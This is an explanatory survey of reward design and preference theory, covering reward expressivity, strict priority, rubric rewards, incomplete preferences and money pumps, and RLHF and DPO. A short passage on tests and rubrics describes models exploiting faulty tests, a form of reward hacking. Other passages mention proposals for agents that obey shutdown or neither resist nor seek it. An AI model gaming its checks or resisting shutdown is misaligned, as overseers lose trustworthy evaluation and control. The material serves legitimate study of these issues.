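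On a grid, the task "always go in the same direction" has four acceptable policies: always north, always east, always south and always west. If a reward depends only on position and movement, making all four optimal means making every direction optimal in every square. The agent can then go north in one square and east in the next and still be optimal. On a three-by-three grid, all 262,144 deterministic policies become optimal, although the designer wanted only four. This kind of reward therefore can't express the task. The designer could instead settle for "always go north", which it can express, or add the agent's first direction to the state.

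The condition also means that a reward function cannot require randomness. If an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too, so no reward function makes the mixture the only optimal policy.

A designer with one deterministic policy in mind can avoid this problem by permitting only one action in each state. But she then has to know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent little to work out. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals as behaviour, arguing that an intelligent agent should do more than carry out a policy that already defines its goal.

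For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. Each algorithm treats the rewards as unknowns and turns each comparison between policies into a linear equation or inequality. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single action.

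They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. Sets were expressible more often under the looser reading than under the strict one, and less often as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are unlikely to resemble the tasks people give agents, so these rates do not measure how often a designer will face the problem.

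A reward that works in one environment can also fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be *able* to return to its starting point. A designer who knows the environment can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. But whether a state allows a return depends on the environment's layout, so no ordinary reward function expresses the instruction in every environment.

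### Several goals and one number

Skalse and Abate mostly require a reward function to rank all policies in the desired order, because training often stops short of the optimum. By this standard, a designer can replace several rewards with one only if her rule for combining them is equivalent to a weighted sum.

Suppose she wants to maximise the lower of the courier's two expected scores. Fast scores 4 for speed and 0 for care, and Careful scores 0 for speed and 4 for care, so the lower score is 0 for both plans. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected score of 2 on both counts, which beats either plan. Under a single reward function, the expected return of the coin toss is halfway between the returns of the two plans, so it can't beat both.

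Risk aversion is also hard to specify with a reward. A designer might prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference with a curve that flattens as the total grows, so each extra unit adds less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, can reproduce such a curve across all possible trajectories when the discount factor is at least 0.5. Two reward functions that order all trajectories the same way must then have returns that differ only by scaling and shifting, and a flattening curve changes the returns in a way that scaling and shifting cannot. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which cannot be determined from the current step alone. A suitable reward does exist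 if the environment branches like a tree, with only one path to each state, because the state then determines what the agent has collected. However, the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to write that reward.

### Strict priority

Under a strict, or *lexicographic*, priority, the designer uses the second goal only to break ties on the first. Suppose that care comes first and speed second. A single number can then rank the four delivery plans correctly. Multiplying care by 100 and adding speed gives Careful 400, Middle 151.5, Fast 4 and Fast-minus 3.

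The weighted sum fails to reproduce strict priority when the agent can randomise. A policy that chooses Careful once in a thousand trips and Fast-minus otherwise has an expected care of 0.004. Fast's is 0, so strict priority ranks the policy above Fast. But the policy's weighted score is 0.4 + 2.997 = 3.397, below Fast's score of 4. A larger weight would correct this case, but the same failure would recur with a policy that chooses Careful even more rarely.

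Some lexicographic orders cannot be represented by any function from policies to real numbers, however clever the formula. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point this out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. The standard argument can be illustrated with an order that ranks policies by expected care first and speed second. Suppose expected care can take any value between 0 and 1, and at each value there is a slow policy and a fast one. The fast policy needs a higher number than the slow one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different levels of care cannot overlap, since any policy with more care must outrank any policy with less. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of care would need a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because all the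 fractions can be arranged in a numbered list, while the values between 0 and 1 are too numerous to list.

Strict priority violates continuity, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. Suppose care takes strict priority over speed, and one plan is more careful than two others that differ only in speed. Then no mixture of the best and worst plans is exactly as good as the middle one. Hausner showed in the 1950s that dropping continuity leads to utilities that are lists of numbers, compared in order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to reinforcement learning. It identifies when preferences require a two-part reward and shows that optimal policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have under a single reward.

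This limitation will matter little to many designers. In a finite environment, a sufficiently large weight on the first goal yields the same optimal policies as strict priority, and only the ranking of the other policies differs. Choosing the weight is hard because how large it must be depends on the environment. Few people would accept an enormous delay to reduce the chance of a scratched parcel by one in a billion, so a large but finite weight may be closer to what they want than strict priority. Some researchers do, however, propose strict priority for obeying instructions to shut down.

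### Rewards as minimum requirements

Several reward functions can succeed where one fails if the designer sets a minimum for each instead of maximising any of them. On the courier's round trip, suppose each hill stretch scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the river road scores 0 on both. The designer requires a total of at least 1 on the first and at least −1 on the second. Taking the river both ways fails the first requirement, and taking the hill both ways fails the second. The two policies that inspect both roads meet both requirements.

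This is a simplified version of an example from Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). Miura proves that such requirements can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one lead the agent to take the same actions in the same states equally often. No reward can distinguish two such policies.

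The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the deterministic policies lie at its corners. A flat cut can remove any one corner without touching the others, and each minimum requirement makes one such cut. At worst, the designer needs one reward function for each unacceptable policy. That could be an enormous number, and Miura offers no algorithm for finding the reward functions.

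The result also covers only deterministic policies. A courier that tosses a coin before each stretch takes the hill road once per trip on average, so it meets both requirements. But it uses the same road both ways on half of its trips, so a requirement on averages does not guarantee that any particular trip is acceptable.

### When one reward is enough

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues examine exactly what conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be true. They start with preferences over gambles on histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, a utility function over whole histories exists. The designer can then define the reward for each step as the increase in utility from that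 step, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

A fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. When the same morning step comes before two possible afternoons, the axiom requires that the step multiply the difference in value between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on the step. The step can shrink or remove the difference, but cannot reverse it. The firm's preference for having both roads inspected violates this axiom, because the road the courier takes on the way out determines which road is better on the way back.

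A Markov reward function and a discount factor can represent preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms. The discount factor may differ from step to step, whereas most algorithms use a constant one. Subramani and colleagues point out that this makes the result more permissive than ordinary practice.

The axioms help explain why some reasonable-sounding objectives do not fit. Suppose the firm wants the fastest delivery for which expected care is at least 2. It then prefers Careful to Fast, which falls short on care. Now suppose each plan is mixed half and half with Careful. Mixing Careful with itself just gives Careful, which scores 0 for speed. Mixing Fast with Careful gives expected scores of 2 for speed and 2 for care, so the firm prefers that mixture. This reversal of preference violates independence.

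Someone who trusts independence will take this as a reason to revise the objective, while someone with good reasons for the minimum will doubt that independence applies. The theorem doesn't establish who is right. It also doesn't cover the dispatcher who cannot rank Fast and Careful, because completeness is its first axiom.

A related dispute is over what maximising reward can produce. *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, argues that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number is an inadequate basis for developing general intelligence and aligning it with human wishes. Their reply relies on qualitative arguments and biological evidence, not on theorems about which tasks a reward can express.

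These theorems do not refute Silver and his co-authors, since maximising one reward in a rich environment might produce a highly capable agent even if no reward captures a particular person's wishes. Precup and Singh, two of those co-authors, also worked on Abel and colleagues' paper about tasks that rewards cannot express. The theorems give more support to Vamplew's argument about alignment, which depends on whether the reward matches what someone wants, but only for people whose considered preferences break the axioms.

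### Tests and rubrics

Developers who train language models often score a finished answer instead of each step. The score can be 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct or if code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Such *verifiable rewards* specify a set of acceptable answers, since every answer that passes gets the same score. A model can give any mixture of passing answers without lowering its score. The round-trip problem does not arise, because the score can depend on the whole answer.

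A test treats all passing answers as equally good, which is different from leaving them unranked. Suppose a test passes any delivery plan that scores at least 3 for speed or for care. Fast and Careful both pass, and the test ranks neither above the other, which is what the dispatcher wants. But Fast-minus also passes, so the test rates it equal to Fast, although she prefers Fast. A small bonus for speed would put Fast ahead of Fast-minus, but also ahead of Careful.

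Many questions have no answer that a program can check, so developers also use *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a language model decides whether each criterion holds. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is the fraction of the total absolute weight that belongs to desirable features the response has and undesirable features it lacks.

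Suppose a courier's rubric gives 3 for arriving within an hour, 2 for an undamaged parcel and −1 for blocking a driveway, with the total scaled to run from 0 to 1. If neither blocks a driveway, a punctual courier that damages the parcel scores (3 + 0 + 1)/6, or about 0.67, and a late courier that delivers it intact scores (0 + 2 + 1)/6 = 0.5. The weights determine how much speed counts relative to care, even if nobody has considered that trade-off.

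Another model may set that exchange rate. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) prompts a language model to write the criteria and choose their weights, using the question and a reference answer. The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models propose criteria independently and a second stage merges them. A program then checks the criteria it can match against a known target, such as a time or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and only the rest require a judgement about language.

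Developers can also combine a test with a rubric. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, uses

R = αR_ans + (1 − α)R_rub,

where R_ans is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, R_rub is the share of the rubric's weight that the response earns, and α sets the balance. With α = 0.5, a correct answer that earns 60 per cent of the rubric scores 0.8. A confirmed pitfall cancels both kinds of credit.

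This veto gives strict priority to avoiding pitfalls only within a single response. A model that falls into a pitfall in one response out of ten and gets full marks for the rest averages 0.9, which is a higher expected reward than that of a model that never falls into one but averages 0.8. Training on the average therefore still trades a few violations for better answers elsewhere.

Tests and rubrics can also put the boundary of the acceptable set in the wrong place. Training discourages correct answers that a test rejects, while faulty answers that it accepts give the model no reason to avoid them and may lead it to exploit the test's error. A judge applying a rubric can make the same mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) checks for undeserved credit by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and seeing whether the judge still awards the points.

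Even tests that experts have chosen carefully can be unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming tasks in which automated tests decide whether a model has fixed a software problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken.

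The audit's figure is only a rough indication of how often such tests misjudge an answer, because the audit covered an evaluation rather than a training reward, and a task can be broken for reasons other than a misplaced boundary. The rate in any developer's training data could be higher or lower. The faults would matter more in training, because a faulty test used as a reward changes what the model learns to do rather than only distorting its score.

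## Sets of utility functions and how an agent chooses with them

No single utility function represents the dispatcher's preferences, but the utility set of speed and care does. Dubra and colleagues proved more generally that if someone's preferences satisfy the classical axioms other than completeness, some utility set represents them.

### The theorem without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected that a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They thought it would be more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it. Dubra and colleagues worked out the idea.

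Suppose a person's judgements of the form "p is at least as good as q" are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity, but leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any two lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. If one function in the set favours p and another favours q, the two lotteries are incomparable. The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes, and also infinite ranges of outcomes that are "compact" in the mathematical sense, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars.

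The proof is easiest to understand geometrically. Independence implies that whether a change is an improvement depends only on the probabilities it shifts. For example, moving a tenth of the probability from Fast-minus to Fast is an improvement however the other nine tenths are distributed. Scaling an improvement up or down gives another improvement, and so does combining two. The improvements therefore form a cone with its tip at "no change". A closed convex cone is the set of points that lie on a given side of each of several flat boundaries through the tip, and each boundary corresponds to a utility function. If the preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space and one boundary describes it. If they have gaps, the cone is narrower and needs more boundaries.

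Describing the dispatcher's cone takes two utility functions. Some people's preferences require infinitely many, even with only four possible outcomes, because the cone is then three-dimensional and can be round.

The continuity axiom in this theorem is slightly stronger than the usual one. It requires that if every lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. Strict priority for care also violates this axiom. Under that priority, a policy that chooses Careful with any positive probability and Fast-minus otherwise is better than Fast. But as that probability shrinks to zero, the policy approaches Fast-minus, which is worse than Fast.

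### When two sets mean the same thing

A single utility function is unique up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Dubra and colleagues prove a counterpart for sets. Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone together with the constant functions. This cone contains every function formed by adding nonnegative multiples of functions in the set and any constant, along with the limits of such functions.

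For the dispatcher, the collection contains every function of the form

a × speed + b × care + c,

where a and b are zero or more and c is any number. A designer can add the average of speed and care to the original pair without changing the preferences, because whenever speed and care both favour a plan, their average does too. She can also multiply speed by ten and add 3 to care. But if she replaces care with the sum of speed and care, the preferences change. Fast then scores 4 and 4, and Careful scores 0 and 4, so the new pair ranks Fast above Careful, which the dispatcher declined to do.

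A utility set is therefore as precise a specification as a single utility function. It leaves the choice between Fast and Careful open because the dispatcher's preferences don't settle it.

In 1962, Aumann had instead looked for a single function that agrees with every preference the person does have. The sum of speed and care is one such function for the dispatcher, and it gives Fast 4, Fast-minus 3, Careful 4 and Middle 3. An agent that maximises it will never choose a plan that another plan beats. However, nobody could recover her preferences from these numbers, because the tie between Fast and Careful looks like indifference. Dubra and colleagues show that such a function always exists under their axioms, but they regard the lost information as a major disadvantage.

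### Four rules for choosing

The utility set represents what the dispatcher prefers, but an agent still needs a rule for choosing when she has no preference. The table lists the information that four common rules require. A plan's regret on a score is how far it falls short of the best available plan on that score.

| Plan | Speed | Care | Lower score | Regret on speed | Regret on care | Larger regret |
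|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast-minus | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coin toss between Fast and Careful | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The most permissive rule, *maximality*, discards a plan only if some other plan beats it. If the agent must pick one of the four fixed plans, this leaves Fast, Careful and Middle.

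A stricter rule keeps only plans that are best for some weighting of speed and care. Fast and Careful pass, but Middle doesn't. If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, Fast scores 4w and Careful scores 4(1 − w). At least one of these scores is 2 or more, and Middle always scores 1.5.

The two rules disagree about Middle only because the agent can't randomise. If it could, maximality would discard Middle as well, because the coin toss beats it on both counts. More generally, if an agent can mix a finite number of plans freely, any mixture that no other mixture beats is best for some weighting.

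The dispatcher might object that the coin toss always leaves one score at 0, while Middle delivers every parcel reasonably fast and reasonably intact. If she prefers Middle for this reason, the numbers in the table measure speed and care but are not her utilities, because with those utilities she would prefer the coin toss. The designer should then change the numbers.

Under the other two rules, the agent chooses a compromise. If it maximises the lower score, it chooses Middle when limited to fixed plans, with a lower score of 1.5, and the coin toss when it can randomise, with a lower score of 2. Minimising the larger regret leads to the same choices, and the larger regret is 2.5 for Middle and 2 for the coin toss.

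These two rules depend on information that the dispatcher's preferences do not contain. Adding 3 to every care score leaves her preferences unchanged, but the lower scores become 3 for Fast, 3 for Fast-minus, 0 for Careful and 1.5 for Middle, so Fast and Fast-minus now tie for the best worst case. Adding a constant does not change regret, but rescaling does. If the designer multiplies the speed scores by ten, Middle's larger regret rises to 25 while Fast's stays at 4, so the regret rule selects Fast. To use either rule, a designer first has to put speed and care on a common scale, and choosing that scale is a judgement about their relative importance.

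Regret also depends on which plans are available. If the agent can choose only between Fast and Middle, the best available care score is 1.5. Fast's largest regret is then 1.5 and Middle's is 2.5, so the rule selects Fast. Adding Careful raises Fast's largest regret to 4, and the rule switches to Middle, even though the agent never chooses Careful.

The worst-case rule has a different flaw. The dispatcher prefers Fast to Fast-minus, but the rule ties them because each plan's lower score is 0. The designer can avoid this by first discarding every plan that another plan beats, then applying the rule.

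Both rules make more sense under reward ambiguity. If one of two candidate rewards is correct and the designer doesn't know which, the worst case is that the less favourable one is correct. Some developers train neural policies to do well in that case. The dispatcher wants both speed and care, so neither reward is wrong. For her, the worst-case rule amounts to a preference for balancing the two, which she may not have.

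### Gambles with incomparable outcomes

A utility set also settles some choices that look open. Suppose the dispatcher has to choose between two gambles where a coin toss decides which plan the courier follows.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fast-minus | Careful |
| Second | Careful | Fast |

The dispatcher has reason to prefer the second gamble, even though the two gambles lead to incomparable plans whichever way the coin lands. Both give her a 50% chance of Careful, but the second pairs it with a 50% chance of Fast and the first with a 50% chance of Fast-minus, which is a worse plan. The second gamble's expected scores are 2 for speed and 2 for care, compared with 1.5 and 2 for the first, so both functions in her utility set rank it at least as high, and the speed function ranks it higher.

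Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend this answer in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They argue that a person is rationally required to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes she prefers. They reject the principle that she need not rank a gamble below another if it is certain not to turn out worse. Anyone who accepts the principle they reject has to give up the representation by a utility set, because Dubra and colleagues' theory identifies a gamble with the probabilities of its outcomes and ignores which outcomes of two gambles would occur together.

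### A money pump

So far the agent has made one choice. Incomplete preferences look less stable when choices come one after another.

Suppose an agent shares the dispatcher's preferences and holds Fast. A trader offers Careful for Fast. The agent has no preference between them, so it might accept. The trader then offers Fast-minus for Careful, and the agent might accept for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with Fast-minus, although it prefers Fast and could have kept it.

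Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this *money pump* to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Thornley calls it non-forcing because an agent with incomplete preferences can refuse either of the trader's offers without acting against any preference. In the pump for circular preferences, by contrast, the agent strictly prefers every trade, so it acts against its preferences if it refuses any of them.

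One way an agent can avoid the pump is to trade only when it strictly prefers what it would get. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, interprets a missing preference as a tendency to keep whatever one has. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free, but Wentworth's agent would refuse the trader's first offer. It needs no foresight, and it only has to remember what it currently holds.

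Wentworth shows that such an agent behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. For example, suppose one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. Both will accept replacing plain cheese with either topping, or one topping with both, but each will veto a swap that removes their own topping. For any finite list of options ranked without cycles, some finite committee reproduces the ranking. Wentworth ranks only definite outcomes and leaves uncertainty as an open problem. Dubra and colleagues' theorem covers gambles with known probabilities, where the committee may need infinitely many members.

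The committee's final state depends on where it started. Wentworth sees this as an advantage of the model, because many real systems behave that way. In a financial market, for instance, each trader may maximise a utility function, but the market as a whole may not, because its behaviour depends on how past trades distributed wealth among the traders.

But an agent that always keeps what it has can miss out on something it prefers. Suppose the agent holds Fast-minus, and the trader will first offer Careful for it and then Fast for Careful. Accepting both offers would leave the agent with Fast, which it prefers to Fast-minus. Wentworth's agent refuses the first offer and keeps Fast-minus.

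### Remembering rejected options

Thornley's agent can trade more freely. Its policy is never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up Fast for Careful, it will refuse to trade Careful for Fast-minus. It has no preference between Careful and Fast-minus, so it loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses.

Thornley argues that this policy can never force the agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B, but then C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, so it wouldn't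 have turned A down.

An agent needs foresight for this guarantee but can escape the simple pump without it. If it remembers giving up Fast, it can refuse Fast-minus even if the second offer surprises it. But without foresight, it might give up Fast for an unknown option and then find that its only choices are Fast-minus and something even slower, both of which the policy forbids. Thornley would blame the agent's ignorance for this loss, since an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake.

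The agent does need memory, however. An agent that holds Careful should refuse Fast-minus if it gave up Fast, but it may accept Fast-minus if it began with Careful. If its policy depends only on what it holds now, it can't treat the two cases differently. As with the courier's round trip, adding the relevant history to the state fixes this.

Thornley also disputes a broader claim, made for years in discussions of AI safety, that *coherence theorems* prove an agent will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards unless it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley checked the theorems that people cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention such strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete preferences. Money pumps are arguments rather than theorems, and they depend on assumptions about how the agent behaves. Johan Gustafsson's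 2022 book presents a money pump for each of the four classical axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. An agent that can escape the pump for completeness therefore escapes all four.

The policy as Thornley words it still doesn't prevent missed gains. An agent that holds Fast-minus and declines to trade has not previously turned down anything better, so the policy allows it to keep Fast-minus, even if two trades would have gotten it Fast.

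### Completing preferences by contract

A later argument against incomplete preferences is based on missed gains. In June 2023, Wentworth retracted his 2019 claim that a committee of this kind need not be doing anything wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that the committee's members can all do better by agreeing in advance to fill the gaps in its preferences.

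In one example, John and David have to share a pizza. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They agree to give up these vetoes. They now have a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third, and they can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

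The deal may be unfair if one kind of offer comes up more often than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell make it random. In the courier example, suppose 30 trips start with Fast-minus, and each gets one offer to switch to Careful. Another ten start with Careful, and each gets one offer to switch to Fast. A committee of speed and care rejects all 40 offers, because every switch makes one member worse off. Now suppose the members agree beforehand to accept all ten switches from Careful to Fast, and to draw lots for a one-in-three chance of accepting all 30 switches from Fast-minus to Careful.

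| Plan | Trips without the contract | Expected trips with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-minus | 30 | 20 |
| Careful | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 |

In expectation, ten trips move from Fast-minus to Fast. Total speed rises from 90 to 100, and total care stays at 40.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract of this kind is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is incomparable to both. The small improvement argument uses this same pattern to establish incomparability. Once the committee has removed every such pattern, a utility function can describe its choices by treating any remaining gaps in its preferences as ties. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable and that an agent has an incentive to complete them.

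The argument depends heavily on the members being able to make binding commitments. When an offer to switch from Careful to Fast arrives, the care member prefers to refuse, and the contract works only if that member can't veto the switch. The members also need to agree on which offers are likely, because they choose the probabilities to balance the expected number of switches.

Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that it is odd for their committee to ignore the future when it considers a trade but think carefully about it when it signs the contract. They suggest that the foresight could come from elsewhere, such as a designer or a training process that shapes the agent's preferences before it starts trading. They present the post as an intuitive sketch rather than a rigorous proof.

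### A rule for planners

An agent could also obtain these gains by planning ahead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal rule for doing so and proves that agents who follow it never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

The agent considers whole plans (sequences of choices) instead of one trade at a time. It rules out any plan it considers worse than another available plan, and any it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. At each later choice, it applies the same test to the plans still open to it, and also rules out any that were worse than an acceptable plan at an earlier choice. It can choose any of the remaining plans.

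In the money pump, the agent can keep Fast, trade once for Careful, or trade twice and end up with Fast-minus. The first plan beats the third, so the agent ends up with Fast or Careful. If it trades once, the later test stops it from accepting Fast-minus. In the missed-gain case, the agent starts with Fast-minus and can trade once for Careful or twice for Fast. The plan to reach Fast beats the plan to keep Fast-minus, so the agent has to make the first trade, and it then keeps Careful or trades again for Fast.

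Petersen proves that the guarantee holds for several kinds of planner. Under uncertainty, it holds for planners that choose the plan that looks best now and reconsider at every step, as long as the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Planners that reason backwards from the end don't need that condition. An agent that adopts a plan and sticks to it gets the guarantee most easily, since it never departs from a plan that was acceptable at the start. The first two kinds don't need to commit to a plan in advance, but they do need to know what choices lie ahead and remember which plans they have passed up.

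Petersen's agent also would not reject all 40 offers in the courier example, because accepting ten switches of each kind gives more speed and the same care. Petersen argues that Wentworth and Lorell reach their conclusion only because they start with an agent that cannot plan ahead when it trades. Avoiding loss therefore does not require the agent to complete its preferences, though it might still behave as if it had completed them.

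### Acting as if preferences were complete

Wentworth pressed this objection in the comments on Petersen's post. He suggested that the agent picks one of its acceptable plans at the start and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. In his view, the rule moves completion to the start rather than preventing it.

The result about mixtures supports him up to a point. If an agent can randomise and chooses a policy for its whole life that no other policy beats, that policy is best for some weighting of speed and care. An observer could then describe the agent as maximising a single utility function.

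Petersen replies that the description fails when used to predict another choice. Suppose the agent can choose between Fast, Fast-minus and Careful, and might pick either Fast or Careful. An observer could explain this by saying it values Fast and Careful equally. Suppose its options are then Fast, Careful and a slightly more careful plan that scores 0 for speed and 5 for care. An agent that valued Fast and Careful equally would have to choose the new plan, but the agent with incomplete preferences might still choose Fast.

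Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on what the designer needs. To predict what an agent will choose across many different menus, she should keep the gaps in its preferences in her model rather than fill them in. If she is worried about what one agent will do over one long plan, Wentworth's objection matters more, because the agent will trade speed against care at some rate even though nobody chose that rate.

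In the case of the missed gain, an agent that holds Fast-minus has to trade it for Careful to keep open the chance of getting Fast. One commenter on Petersen's post objected that the agent is then reliably choosing one incomparable option over another. Petersen answered that the agent is still free to end with either Fast or Careful. That may satisfy a designer who cares only about the final outcome, but it won't satisfy one who wants the agent never to work towards moving between incomparable situations, as in proposals for agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown.

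Agents also meet options they did not foresee. Suppose an agent chooses Careful over Fast and then receives an unexpected offer of Fast-minus. It has to keep Careful to avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had, although it could have chosen either option if it had not already turned down Fast. Petersen calls this effect of past choices *trammelling*, and the worry is that enough such episodes would complete the agent's preferences.

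He proves that this has a limit. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. Then, however many surprises it meets, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. Intuitively, this is because the best option in each class is never worse than anything the agent has turned down.

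The proof assumes that comparability is transitive, and the four courier plans satisfy this. Fast and Fast-minus form one class, and Careful and Middle each form their own. But the assumption fails if we add a plan that scores 0 for both speed and care. The dispatcher can compare that plan with Fast and with Careful, since both beat it, but she still can't compare Fast with Careful. Most utility sets over a wide range of options will have the same problem, so Petersen's limit does not apply to them as it stands.

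## Fitting one reward score to human comparisons

A test or rubric requires someone to say in advance what a good answer contains. People who cannot do that for a poem or an explanation can often still say which of two they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) relies on this ability.

### From choices to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first train a language model on high-quality example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, people pick the better answer in each pair, and developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. In the last phase, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so its answers score higher.

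To fit the scores, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the formula for noisy comparisons from earlier, applied to whole answers. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

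where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A lead of 0 gives 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Minimising the total loss finds the scores that make people's choices most probable.

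The formula uses only the difference between two scores, and people compare only answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore add the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing the predictions. For example, scores of 2 and 1 predict a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101. These are equivalent rewards, and developers often pick one version by shifting the scores so that they average zero for each prompt. A poem with a score of 5 is also not necessarily better than a proof with a score of 3, because people never compared answers to different prompts.

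Real choices are hard to predict from such scores. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the models four extra measurements of each answer, including its length and toxicity, raised the best result to 0.84. So some of the original shortfall came from the models failing to extract information from the text, not from people being inconsistent. The labels are also a difficulty, because an annotator may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and clarity, but the data set records only which answer won.

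### Training with and without a reward model

In the last phase, the language model maximises

expected score − β × KL(policy, reference).

The reference is the model from the first phase. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty helps keep the policy from drifting towards unfamiliar answers that the reward model may score wrongly.

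This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding 100 to every answer's score multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same too.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula can be inverted to get a score from any policy. The score for each answer is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in comparisons. Developers can put this score straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the policy until it fits people's choices. This method is called *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO.

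Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference gives two answers equal probability, while the policy now gives them 80 and 20 per cent. The implied difference in score is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, which predicts that people pick the first answer two thirds of the time. If people pick it more often than that, training raises the first answer's probability further.

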